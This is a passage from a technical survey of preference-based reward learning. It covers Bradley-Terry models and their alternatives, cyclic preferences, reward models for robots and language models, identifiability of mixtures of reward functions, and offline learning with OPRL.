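Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup, grasps it and drops it, with step rewards of 1, 1 and −2. The plain sum is 0, the same as for an idle arm that earns no reward. If the steps are weighted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is −1.1, and the clip has a 25 per cent chance of being preferred to one of the idle arm. A reward that depends on the past can also represent a request such as "put the cup back where you found it", since the cup's final position alone does not show whether the robot complied.

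Kim and colleagues report that their method learned various control tasks from real human labels where earlier methods failed. But when they train the policy, they use the step rewards without the weights, so the agent maximises a different total from the one that explained the labels. A policy that sees only the current state may also be unable to earn a reward that depends on what happened earlier. A plain sum is easiest to justify for clips of a second or two, in which one moment is less likely to outweigh the rest.

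### Ties and strength of preference

The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie no probability at all, which is why the usual method records it as half a win for each side. Rao and Kupper proposed an alternative in 1967. In terms of noisy scores, the person names a winner only if the two impressions differ by more than a threshold $c$. If the first clip's score is higher by $d$, then

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-c)}}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,d+c}},$$

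and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $c = 0.5$, equally good clips tie 24 per cent of the time, and clips whose scores differ by 2 tie 11 per cent of the time. Like the half-and-half label, a tie in this model pulls the two scores together. The difference is that a declared winner counts as stronger evidence, because the person could have called a tie. When the scores start out equal, the push from a declared win is 0.62 instead of 0.5.

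People can often say how much better one option is. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use such judgments to teach a robot what to avoid and how important it is to avoid it. In their example, one path across a grid stays on good squares, a second crosses a bad square and a third crosses a slightly worse one. The expert ranks every pair, but the rankings alone do not show that the first path is far better than the other two. Their remedy is to subtract a margin $m$ from the winner's side:

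$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta \bar R_i - \beta \bar R_j - m)}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward per step, since paths differ in length, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert chooses. In the grid example, the expert says that the gap between the first two paths is about twice the gap between the last two. The researchers then tune the margins until the learned rewards reflect this.

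If the scores differ by 1 and the margin is 2, the formula gives the winner a 27 per cent chance instead of 73 per cent. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart well beyond the point where the ordinary loss would have little effect. Papadimitriou and Brown borrowed the margin from image classification, but the formula is the same as Rao and Kupper's probability of a win with $m$ as the threshold. This suggests that "much better" means the person's impressions differed by more than $m$.

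The method also reduces the number of judgments, because the expert can sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Ten demonstrations in each of three groups yield 300 pairs. In one simulated navigation task, the algorithm had to infer the penalties for entering two regions. One penalty was 10 and the other was 100. Papadimitriou and Brown report that, across their experiments, their method recovered constraints of differing severity more accurately than earlier methods.

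Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people choose the worse option shows how much better the other one is. The criticism that the model fails to capture this margin is therefore too strong, though it does apply to an expert who never errs. Asking people for the margin supplies the missing information, but requires the numerical judgments that comparisons were meant to avoid.

Comparisons also can't say whether both options are bad. For language models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by replacing the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. For example:

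| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, B wins with probability 0.11, and the ratings are equal with probability 0.26. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape.

A wide distribution could show that the model is unsure, but the training objective tends to push the preferred response towards the top rating and the other towards the bottom, whatever their absolute quality. The paper therefore labels some responses good, normal or bad to move their ratings into the matching part of the scale. These labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on network size. The gain in ranking is small, but ranking isn't the main purpose of an absolute scale.

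### The shape of the noise

The Bradley-Terry formula also fixes how quickly choices become reliable as the gap in score grows. Sun and colleagues describe an interpretation in which each annotator is perfectly consistent, adding a personal bias to each response's true value and always picking the higher total. The randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair, and the model follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. On this interpretation, the size of a fitted gap depends on how much annotators differ, and asking the same person twice would produce the same answer. The spread of biases must also be the same for every pair, although people surely differ more about two poems than about two answers to an arithmetic problem.

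The function that turns a gap in return into a probability is called the *link function*. A linear link is one alternative to the logistic curve. With the same slope at zero, it reaches certainty at a gap of 2, where the Bradley-Terry model still expects the worse option to win 12 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, propose a method that does not need to know the link. It has no reward model, and improves the policy directly:

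1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old policy and the changed one, and ask which did better. Repeat this several times if possible.
3. If the changed policy wins the majority vote, move the parameters in the direction of the change. If it loses, move them the opposite way.

The proof mainly requires that an option be more likely to be chosen when its advantage in return is larger. It also requires a smooth link function that treats the two options symmetrically.

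A majority vote can still pick the wrong policy when returns vary. Suppose one policy always returns 1, and another returns 10 one time in five and otherwise 0, for an average of 2. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the second policy's run only 42 per cent of the time, so the first policy wins the vote despite its lower average. In their theory, Zhang and Ying therefore have the judge compare the average quality of two batches of runs, though they concede that people may not be able to do this accurately for large batches.

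They tested the method on two simulated robots, with one pair of runs per update and a simulated judge that used either link. ZPG, their earlier method, updates the policy similarly but assumes the logistic link. The evolution strategy changes the policy at random and keeps whichever version the judge prefers, so it assumes no link. The figures are average returns over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
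|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses under the linear link to its wrong assumption about the link; they say it still moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount. However, the evolution strategy assumes no link and still lost over 400 points on Hopper, so the linear judge's labels may simply have been less useful to some methods. The reward-model method ended up worse than its starting policy under both links, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a wrong link would harm a reward model that otherwise worked.

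### Preferences that go in circles

All of these changes except the most general ones keep the idea that better options have higher scores. Suppose instead that a person watches a robot walk with three gaits, and chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80 per cent of the time, as in a game of rock-paper-scissors. If all three pairs come up equally often, each gait wins half its comparisons. The best Bradley-Terry fit then gives them equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, with an average loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A model that knew the true probabilities would reach

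$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500.$$

More labels or a larger network would not close this gap. If researchers compare some pairs more often than others, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs they happened to compare most. For example, the model ranks A first if most comparisons are between A and B, but B first if most are between B and C.

A *general preference model* avoids this by taking both options as input and predicting the probability directly. One way to keep its answers consistent when the options swap places is to compute

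$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g(x,y)-g(y,x))}},$$

where $g$ is a neural network. Nothing prevents this model from predicting 80 per cent for all three pairs.

The agent then needs a new goal, since no gait is the best. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred behaviour. The solution is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

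$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In the example, a robot that uses each gait a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival, while one that always uses the same gait loses 80 per cent of its comparisons against one of the other gaits. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, solving the game gives the same result as choosing the option with the highest score.

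Munos and colleagues applied this approach to a language model that summarises text. It is harder to apply to robots, because the probability of winning is for a whole clip and doesn't show which steps contributed to it. Someone who wants a robot to walk may also not want one that keeps changing its gait.

Researchers disagree about how often people really have cyclic preferences. Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, found repeatable cycles in choices between gambles, but he had picked participants who already showed signs of them. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined his data and those of more than 20 other studies. They found that many of the data sets were consistent with people always having a transitive ranking in mind, but one that changes from moment to moment. Pooled labels can also form a cycle when people disagree,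 even if each person's preferences are transitive.

Researchers can't tell from the usual training data whether human preferences contain cycles. To detect a cycle, they need repeated comparisons of all three pairs among the same three options, but Sun and colleagues note that a response in a language-model dataset typically appears in a single comparison.

A milder failure seems more likely in practice. People might compare a clip of a clean hop, the same clip with a slight stumble, and a clip of a crawl. They might prefer the clean hop to the stumble 99 per cent of the time and be evenly split between the stumble and the crawl. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict that they prefer the clean hop to the crawl 99 per cent of the time too. But someone who can't decide between hopping and crawling would probably still be undecided once the stumble was gone. A small difference in quality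 is easier to judge between nearly identical clips than between very different ones, and the model can't represent this because it gives each clip a single score.

Giving each item a probability distribution over ratings, instead of a single fixed rating, relaxes the restriction a little. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine. But no three independent distributions can make all three probabilities exceed about 62 per cent, so they cannot produce the 80 per cent cycle.

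### Classifiers and joint comparisons

Some alternatives keep one score per option but drop the Bradley-Terry loss. For uses in which only the order of the rewards matters, Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two separate training examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser 0. The classifier predicts how likely a response is to win without taking its opponent as input, and the log-odds of that prediction are the response's score.

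In the earlier example, the items with strengths 4, 2 and 1 won 44, 30 and 16 of their 60 comparisons each, so their log-odds of winning are 1.01, 0 and −1.01. The order is right, but adjacent items differ by 1.01, whereas their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 0.69. The classifier also depends on opponents being assigned fairly evenly. It would give too high a score to an item that met only weak opponents, whereas the Bradley-Terry model corrects for opponents' strength.

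Sun and colleagues did more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, and report that the classifiers worked well. The classifiers' main advantage is convenience, because they can use any standard classification software.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the network both options together. Its reward model for robots, built on a vision-language model, takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each and predicts which video shows the task done better. A second output estimates progress from 0 to 1 at each frame of the first video, without using the second video. A third estimates whether the robot has succeeded. The progress targets give the rewards an absolute scale, which comparisons alone would leave undetermined.

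The training set contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. Software constructed the pairs without new human labels, by matching a successful attempt with a failed one, a video of the right task with a video of another task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards.

To compare this design with Bradley-Terry, the researchers replaced the joint prediction with a separate score for each video. They measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes the model had never seen. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.325 with the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.643 with the joint prediction (the accompanying text gives 0.655). Ignoring ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 66 to 82 per cent.

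This is a large improvement, but it is little evidence about human psychology, because the labels came from rules such as "success beats failure", which a single score can represent perfectly well. Liang and colleagues suggest that the joint design makes better use of the connections the vision-language model already has for relating one part of its input to another. They also suspect that separate scores are harder to keep on a common scale across batches of training data. The Bradley-Terry version did surprisingly poorly, hardly better than a model trained on progress alone, without any comparisons or failed attempts, which scored about 0.3. The Bradley-Terry result may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned that version.

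The ranking test also used the progress output, which scores one video at a time. The joint comparison therefore improved what the network learned during training, and an agent can still receive a reward at each step without a second video. In one experiment, a real robot arm used rewards from this model to practise moving a bowl, and its success rate rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. With rewards from RoboReward, an earlier model, it reached 55 per cent.

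Using the joint comparison itself takes much more computation. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues searched 615 short clips for the 100 most relevant to an instruction. Scoring each clip takes 615 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 188,805. Both approaches found a high proportion of relevant clips. On pairs of attempts of different quality, the joint output picked the better one 82.5 per cent of the time, about the accuracy implied by the single-video ranking. In these tests, there was little reason to use the joint comparison after training.

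### Scalar and generative reward models for language

Another alternative is the *generative reward model*, a language model that writes a critique of one or more responses before judging them. People can read its reasons, whereas a scalar model outputs only a number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares several designs on four benchmarks. The first four rows below show results that the AI laboratory DeepSeek obtained for existing methods, mostly with networks of 27 billion parameters. The last row shows the paper's own model without the quality labels. This model has 32 billion parameters and a different base model. PPE Preference consists of votes by real users, PPE Correctness tests whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

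| Design | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Score from reading both responses | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Language model as judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| Generative, with critique | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| Ordinal ratings | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |

No design is best on every benchmark. The Bradley-Terry model is the best of the five at predicting real users' votes and at recognising correct answers, but on RMB it and the model that reads both responses score well below the other three. According to the paper, Reward Bench questions have leaked into training data. Without that benchmark, the Bradley-Terry and generative models are nearly tied, averaging 64.3 and 64.5. The ordinal model averages 68.5, but it uses a different base network, so we can't tell from the table how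 much of its lead comes from the ratings.

Scalar models still take less computation. To choose the best of 16 responses, a scalar model scores each one once, while a generative model that compares every pair writes 120 critiques. Some generative models score one response at a time, but according to the paper, they often need expensive absolute ratings to match scalar models. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train generative models to reason at greater length before they judge, and the extra computation appears to improve accuracy. The general-purpose judges in the paper's comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so its figures probably understate how well a current language model would judge responses.

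## When the comparisons come from several reward functions

A dataset of preference labels often mixes the answers of several people, or of one person who had different goals on different days. Fitting one reward function to all of them treats the disagreement as noise. The alternative is to learn a *multimodal reward*, which is a set of distinct reward functions, each behind a share of the labels. (The term does not refer to images and text here.)

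### One reward for two people

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a Fetch robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is the usual place for fruit, but it is full, so the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some space but normally holds cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of space but normally holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about which shelf is best.

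Suppose one person likes the top shelf best and another likes the bottom shelf best. Their scores are in the table below. The first person gives 60 per cent of the labels, and each pair of shelves comes up equally often. The last column shows the scores from the best Bradley-Terry fit to the combined labels.

| Shelf | Person 1 | Person 2 | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −2 | 0.23 |
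| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | 2 | −0.23 |

The fitted scores have the right order for person 1 but are far too close together, because person 2's labels cancel most of person 1's. As a result, the scores describe a single, nearly indifferent person, even though both people have strong preferences.

This matters when the reward also depends on something other than the shelf. Suppose the arm can reach the middle shelf more quickly, and both people value the time saved at 1 point. Because they agree, the model would learn the full value of speed from comparisons of fast and slow placements on the same shelf. The middle shelf then has a fitted score of 1 against 0.23 for the top shelf, so the robot uses the middle shelf. Neither person wanted that, since each gives their own favourite shelf a 2 and the quick middle shelf only a 1.

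### What separate pairs can hide

If the two people give equal numbers of labels, the disagreement disappears from the data altogether. When person 1's scores for two shelves differ by $d$, person 2's differ by $-d$, and the combined probability is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=\frac12.$$

In every pair, each shelf is equally likely to be chosen, just as it would be if everyone gave all three shelves the same score. If each label is recorded separately, without who gave it, we can't distinguish the two situations however many labels we collect.

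Asking people to pick the best of three shelves does distinguish the mixture from equal scores. Each person picks the middle shelf with probability $1/(e^2+1+e^{-2})$, so it wins 11.7 per cent of the time under the mixture and 33.3 per cent under equal scores. Full rankings show the split even more clearly. The orders top-middle-bottom and bottom-middle-top each come up 38 per cent of the time under the mixture and 17 per cent under equal scores.

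### When the reward functions are identifiable

Whether this example is typical or exceptional depends on which kind of identifiability we require. A mixture model is *strictly* identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters, whatever their values, except for the order of the groups. It is *generically* identifiable if the exceptions have measure zero, so that parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being an exception.

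Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that mixtures of two or more groups are not strictly identifiable from pairwise comparisons, however many items there are. In their counterexample, every group is indifferent among all the items except one, so the comparisons show only how often that item beats each of the others. If it wins 70 per cent of the time, half the people might choose it with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, or the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.6.

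Longer rankings help because they also show the special item's position. A ranking of $K$ items gives $K-1$ independent frequencies for that position. A mixture of two groups has three unknowns here: the special item's score in each group, and the share of one group. Rankings of three items give only two frequencies, so they can fail too. Rankings of four give three, and Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of four are enough to identify any mixture of two groups.

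Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable from pairs alone if there are at least five items. Counting unknowns shows why five is the threshold. With $n$ items, each group has $n-1$ free scores and the share adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives one probability. Four items therefore give seven unknowns and only six probabilities, while five items give nine unknowns and ten probabilities.

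Enough equations can still have more than one solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the equations as polynomials and use algebra software to check one mixture of five items. The equations for that mixture have exactly two solutions, which are the same mixture with the groups' names swapped. A result from algebraic geometry then extends this to almost all mixtures of five items. Each further item adds two unknown scores, which satisfy linear equations that almost always have a unique solution.

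This qualifies a claim that Myers and colleagues made the year before. They took the earlier theory to mean that reward learning from pairwise comparisons could not be extended to several reward functions, because someone can construct cases in which it fails. Such cases exist however many items there are. The two people with opposite tastes would still produce only coin flips if we added 50 shelves to which both gave a score of zero. But for two groups and five or more items, such failures are exceptional.

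The new theorem is less reassuring in practice because it assumes that we know every pair's probability exactly. Near an exception, the evidence for more than one reward function is very weak. If person 1 gave 55 per cent of the labels instead of half, the top shelf would beat the middle one 53.8 per cent of the time, and the middle shelf would beat the bottom one equally often. A single set of scores would then predict that the top shelf beats the bottom one 57.6 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 54.8 per cent. This discrepancy would reach two standard errors only after nearly 4,000 comparisons of each pair. Even then, it would show only that one reward function is not enough, not what the two are. If people instead chose the best of all three shelves, about 20 choices would make the shortage of votes for the middle shelf equally clear. The weak evidence from pairs matters because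 people would most want to know about a disagreement when two groups of similar size have opposed tastes.

For more than two groups, the main positive result concerns rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of $M$ groups is generically identifiable from full rankings of $K$ items, for $K$ of at least six, if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!\,,$$

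where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six or seven items are therefore enough for two groups, rankings of eight for six groups, and rankings of ten for 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since rankings of four already identify two groups. The same paper shows that strict identifiability fails once $M$ reaches $(K+1)/2$. With eight items and six groups, then, exceptions exist but have measure zero.

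These conditions affect how much to trust the groups an algorithm finds. Zhao and colleagues point to a 2008 analysis that fitted four groups to the ballots from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Four groups are too many for strict identifiability with five candidates, and the generic identifiability result applies only to six or more. A quite different set of blocs might therefore have fitted the ballots equally well.

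### Learning a mixture from rankings

Myers and colleagues turned this theory into a method for robots. They assume that there are $M$ reward functions, each a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, $R_m(\xi)=\omega_m^\top\Phi(\xi)$, and that function $m$ lies behind a share $\alpha_m$ of the answers. A person ranks $K$ trajectories according to the Plackett-Luce model. If we number the trajectories in the order in which the person puts them, the probability of the ranking is

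$$P(\xi_1\succ\dots\succ\xi_K)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}.$$

The sum over reward functions is outside the product because a single reward function governs the whole ranking, which is where the extra information comes from. For the two people with equal shares, the order top-middle-bottom has a probability of 0.763 under person 1's scores and 0.002 under person 2's, so the probability that person 1 gave such a ranking is 99.8 per cent. After a single choice of the top shelf over the middle one, the probability that person 1 made it would be only 88 per cent.

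The method repeats three steps.

1. **Sample plausible mixtures.** By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights and shares, given the answers so far, is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of those answers. The algorithm can calculate this product for any one set but can't draw from the distribution directly. It uses the *Metropolis-Hastings* method, which starts from a guess and proposes small random changes. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and accepts one that lowers it only some of the time. Myers and colleagues ran 100 such chains for 200 steps and kept the last state of each, because a single long chain tended to stay around one explanation of the data.
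2. **Choose a query.** The algorithm looks for the set of trajectories whose ranking should give the highest information gain about the weights and shares. Six trajectories have 720 possible orders, so it simulates an answer from each sampled mixture instead of adding up over all of them. A good query is one whose simulated answers are much more probable under the mixtures that produced them than under the others. A library of 1,000 trajectories contains more than a thousand trillion sets of six, so the search starts from random sets and swaps one trajectory at a time.
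3. **Ask somebody** to rank the chosen set, and add the answer to the data.

The main experiments used two reward functions and six trajectories per query, which satisfies the factorial condition. One library held 1,000 trajectories of LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. The other held 351 recordings of the Fetch robot that differed in shelf, speed, grip on the banana and exact position.

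Myers and colleagues first simulated 100 pairs of experts who each answered according to the model. Over 15 rankings, the error in the learned weights fell when the algorithm fitted two reward functions. When it fitted one, the median error stayed roughly constant and the average became unstable. The error measure partly guaranteed this result. It adds up the distances from the learned weights to both experts' true weights, so a single set of weights could do well only if the experts agreed.

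The tests of query choice are more informative. With 75 simulated pairs of experts, choosing queries by information gain instead of at random cut the data needed to predict rankings to a given accuracy by about 35 per cent in LunarLander and 25 per cent on the Fetch robot. In LunarLander, the researchers also trained a policy on each learned reward, and the policies from information gain did better on the true rewards. On the Fetch robot, the error in the weights did not differ significantly between the two methods.

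Two online studies used real people. In the LunarLander study, 24 participants ranked trajectories under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The software picked the instruction for each query at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and hid the choice from the learning algorithm. Choosing queries by information gain took 9 or 10 rankings to match what random choice achieved with 15, about 35 per cent fewer. In the Fetch study, 26 people worked in pairs, and a random member of the pair answered each query by ranking the recordings according to their own preferences. Information gain needed about 10 per cent fewer rankings in this study. Both methods reached similar accuracy by the end, probably because the recordings differed in so few ways.

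Both studies measured how well the learned mixture predicted ten further rankings. The savings therefore reflect the value of choosing good questions, not how much better a robot would serve people with two reward functions instead of one. The LunarLander participants also followed nearly opposite instructions, and natural disagreements may be harder to separate.

The method's two main limitations are that its rewards are linear in hand-designed features (eight for LunarLander and 13 for the robot) and that someone has to choose $M$ in advance. In a synthetic test with five true reward functions, $M = 5$ and $M = 7$ gave the best predictions, and only $M = 1$ did significantly worse than the rest. Guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low, at least in that test. The queries there had six items, fewer than the factorial condition requires for five reward functions. The method still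 predicted well, but that doesn't show it recovered the five true reward functions.

### Hidden context in neural reward models

A neural reward model trained on everyone's labels usually has no input identifying the person or goal behind each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, with unlimited data, the usual Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks options by their *Borda count*, an option's average probability of beating the alternatives.

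The best Bradley-Terry fit always matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. If all pairs come up equally often, options that won more therefore get higher scores. This is the same order the Borda count gives, and Fang and colleagues list that count among the methods that rank items directly from results, without a model of scores. Under hidden context, training an elaborate network also produces this order.

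That order can differ from the order by average benefit. In the following example, group 1 gives 60 per cent of the labels and group 2 gives 40 per cent.

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

If the data contain only A and B, A wins 53 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Group 2 cares far more about the choice, but its members already choose B almost every time, so a stronger preference could hardly add any more wins for B. When C is added to the data, A beats its two rivals 66 per cent of the time on average and B beats its rivals 70 per cent of the time, so B gets the higher reward, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. For a language model, which of two responses gets the higher reward can therefore depend on which other responses were in the training set.

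Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a distribution of scores for each option. One version of their network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and another assigns a probability to each of several score levels, much like the ordinal ratings described earlier. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters for that option. A system can then rank options by a low percentile instead of the mean to avoid responses that some people would find very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and report that ranking by a low percentile made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers.

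Predicting distributions does not solve the identifiability problem. In the banana example with equal shares, three distributions with the same mean fit the coin flips perfectly whether they are narrow or wide, so you can't tell from the labels that anyone disagrees. The method also gives each option a separate distribution, so even when it detects that opinions about the top and bottom shelves vary, it does not represent that the people who like one dislike the other.

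### Reward models with a hidden variable for the person

To represent that connection, the network needs an input that stays the same across one person's answers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds one. An encoder network takes several comparisons from the same person and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, and the predicted returns go into the Bradley-Terry formula as before.

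Training minimises the usual loss, averaged over values of $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution, plus a penalty that keeps this distribution close to a standard normal. The encoder can produce a $z$ from just a few of a new person's comparisons, and the robot can then follow the corresponding reward.

This extends the mixture to nonlinear rewards, and nobody has to choose the number of groups, because $z$ can vary continuously. A driver can be somewhat cautious rather than either cautious or aggressive. However, the guarantees for mixtures no longer apply, and the network may learn not to use $z$, a common failure in this type of training. Poddar and colleagues experimented with simulated robots and language models, but they also simulated the users and gave them clearly separate preferences.

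### One policy for several groups

Learning several rewards leaves open what the agent should do with them. If it knows whom it is serving, it can use that person's reward. Sometimes one policy has to serve everybody, as when the two people share a kitchen. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for this case in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first learn a reward function for each group by alternating between two steps: assign each person to the reward function that best explains their labels, then refit each function to the people assigned to it. They then train the policy that does best for the group it serves worst:

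$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_h\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_h],$$

where $R_h$ is the return under group $h$'s reward function. In their experiments with language models, this improved results for minority groups without making them worse for the majority.

For the banana, the max-min policy picks the quick middle shelf as a compromise, because that shelf gives each person 1 point, while either of the others gives somebody −2. The single fitted reward had led to the same shelf, but by accident, since it did not reflect how much both people cared.

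The max-min rule depends on the level of each person's scores, which comparisons cannot determine. Adding 5 to all of person 1's scores leaves every choice probability the same, but it makes person 2 the worse off on every shelf, so the robot would then use the bottom shelf. Differences in scale cause a similar problem, since a group that answers more consistently gets larger gaps between its fitted rewards. A max-min method therefore needs some outside convention for comparing one group's rewards with another's. It also gives small groups great influence. If the algorithm puts a few careless labellers in their own group, their random answers could steer the policy for everyone.

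### Inferring the groups or recording who answered

The last two methods use a record of which answers came from the same person, which serves much the same purpose as a ranking. In the banana example with equal shares, if one person compares the top shelf with the middle one and then the middle shelf with the bottom one, each answer on its own is equally likely to go either way. But under the mixture, the person chooses the higher shelf both times or the lower shelf both times in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if people were indifferent. Linking the two answers therefore makes it possible to detect disagreement between people that can't be seen in unlinked comparisons.

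Much of the theory of mixtures relies on this kind of link between comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier proofs assumed either full rankings or several comparisons known to come from the same type of user, which makes the problem solvable with linear algebra. Their own result is harder because it assumes neither. Storing an anonymous number for each labeller would thus be an easy precaution, and far easier than collecting the thousands of extra labels that unlinked pairs may require. It would also make rankings less necessary. Myers and colleagues point out that a person can build a ranking from several pairwise comparisons, and identifying the groups depends on knowing which comparisons belong together.

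Labellers and reward functions do not always match one to one, however. Fitting a separate reward to each person wastes data when many people agree, and one person's preferences may change with the situation. Myers and colleagues give the example of a normally timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. In their LunarLander study, each participant switched between two goals, so a model that assumed one reward per person would have merged the two goals it was supposed to separate. The answers within a single ranking, rather than all of a participant's answers, were linked by a shared goal. A reward model with a hidden variable can handle either case, as long as the comparisons given to the encoder come from the same person in the same situation.

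How much personalisation helps also depends on how much people differ. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for language models on three datasets. The choice of method made a large difference when users strongly disagreed, but personalisation could also make a model less safe. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still described mixtures of Bradley-Terry models as notoriously difficult to analyse, and the proof for unlinked pairs covers only two groups. A team that expects more than two groups has good reason to plan, before collecting any labels, to record who answered or to ask for rankings.

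## Learning a reward and a policy from recorded data

In offline learning, the clips that people compare and the actions that the agent learns both come from a fixed set of recordings, so the algorithm can't collect new behaviour if the labels turn out to be inadequate. The attraction of offline learning is that it's safer, because showing someone an old recording harms nobody, whereas online learning needs either an accurate simulator or a real machine that can make mistakes in the world as it learns.

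### The two stages of OPRL

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) introduces OPRL, a method that learns a reward from the recordings and then a policy from the same recordings.

1. **Draw pairs.** The software cuts the recordings into segments and pairs them at random.
2. **Choose a question.** An ensemble of seven reward models predicts the answer for each pair, and the software shows a person the pair with the most disagreement or the highest information gain, as in online learning.
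3. **Fit the reward.** The reward models train on all the labels so far with the Bradley-Terry loss. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget of questions runs out.
4. **Label every transition.** The reward model assigns a reward to every step in the recordings, including steps from clips that nobody compared.
5. **Train the policy** with an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The last step needs a special algorithm because an ordinary one also estimates the returns of actions that never occur in the recordings. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the policy will favour those actions. An offline agent can't discover the mistake by trying them, as an online agent would.

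Shin and colleagues mostly used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which avoids the problem by imitating only recorded actions. It gives each one the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly returns affect the weights. Suppose two actions occur equally often in some state and lead to returns of 3 and 1. The average is 2, so with $\beta = 1$ the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the policy learns to take the first action 88 per cent of the time.

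### Removing the reward

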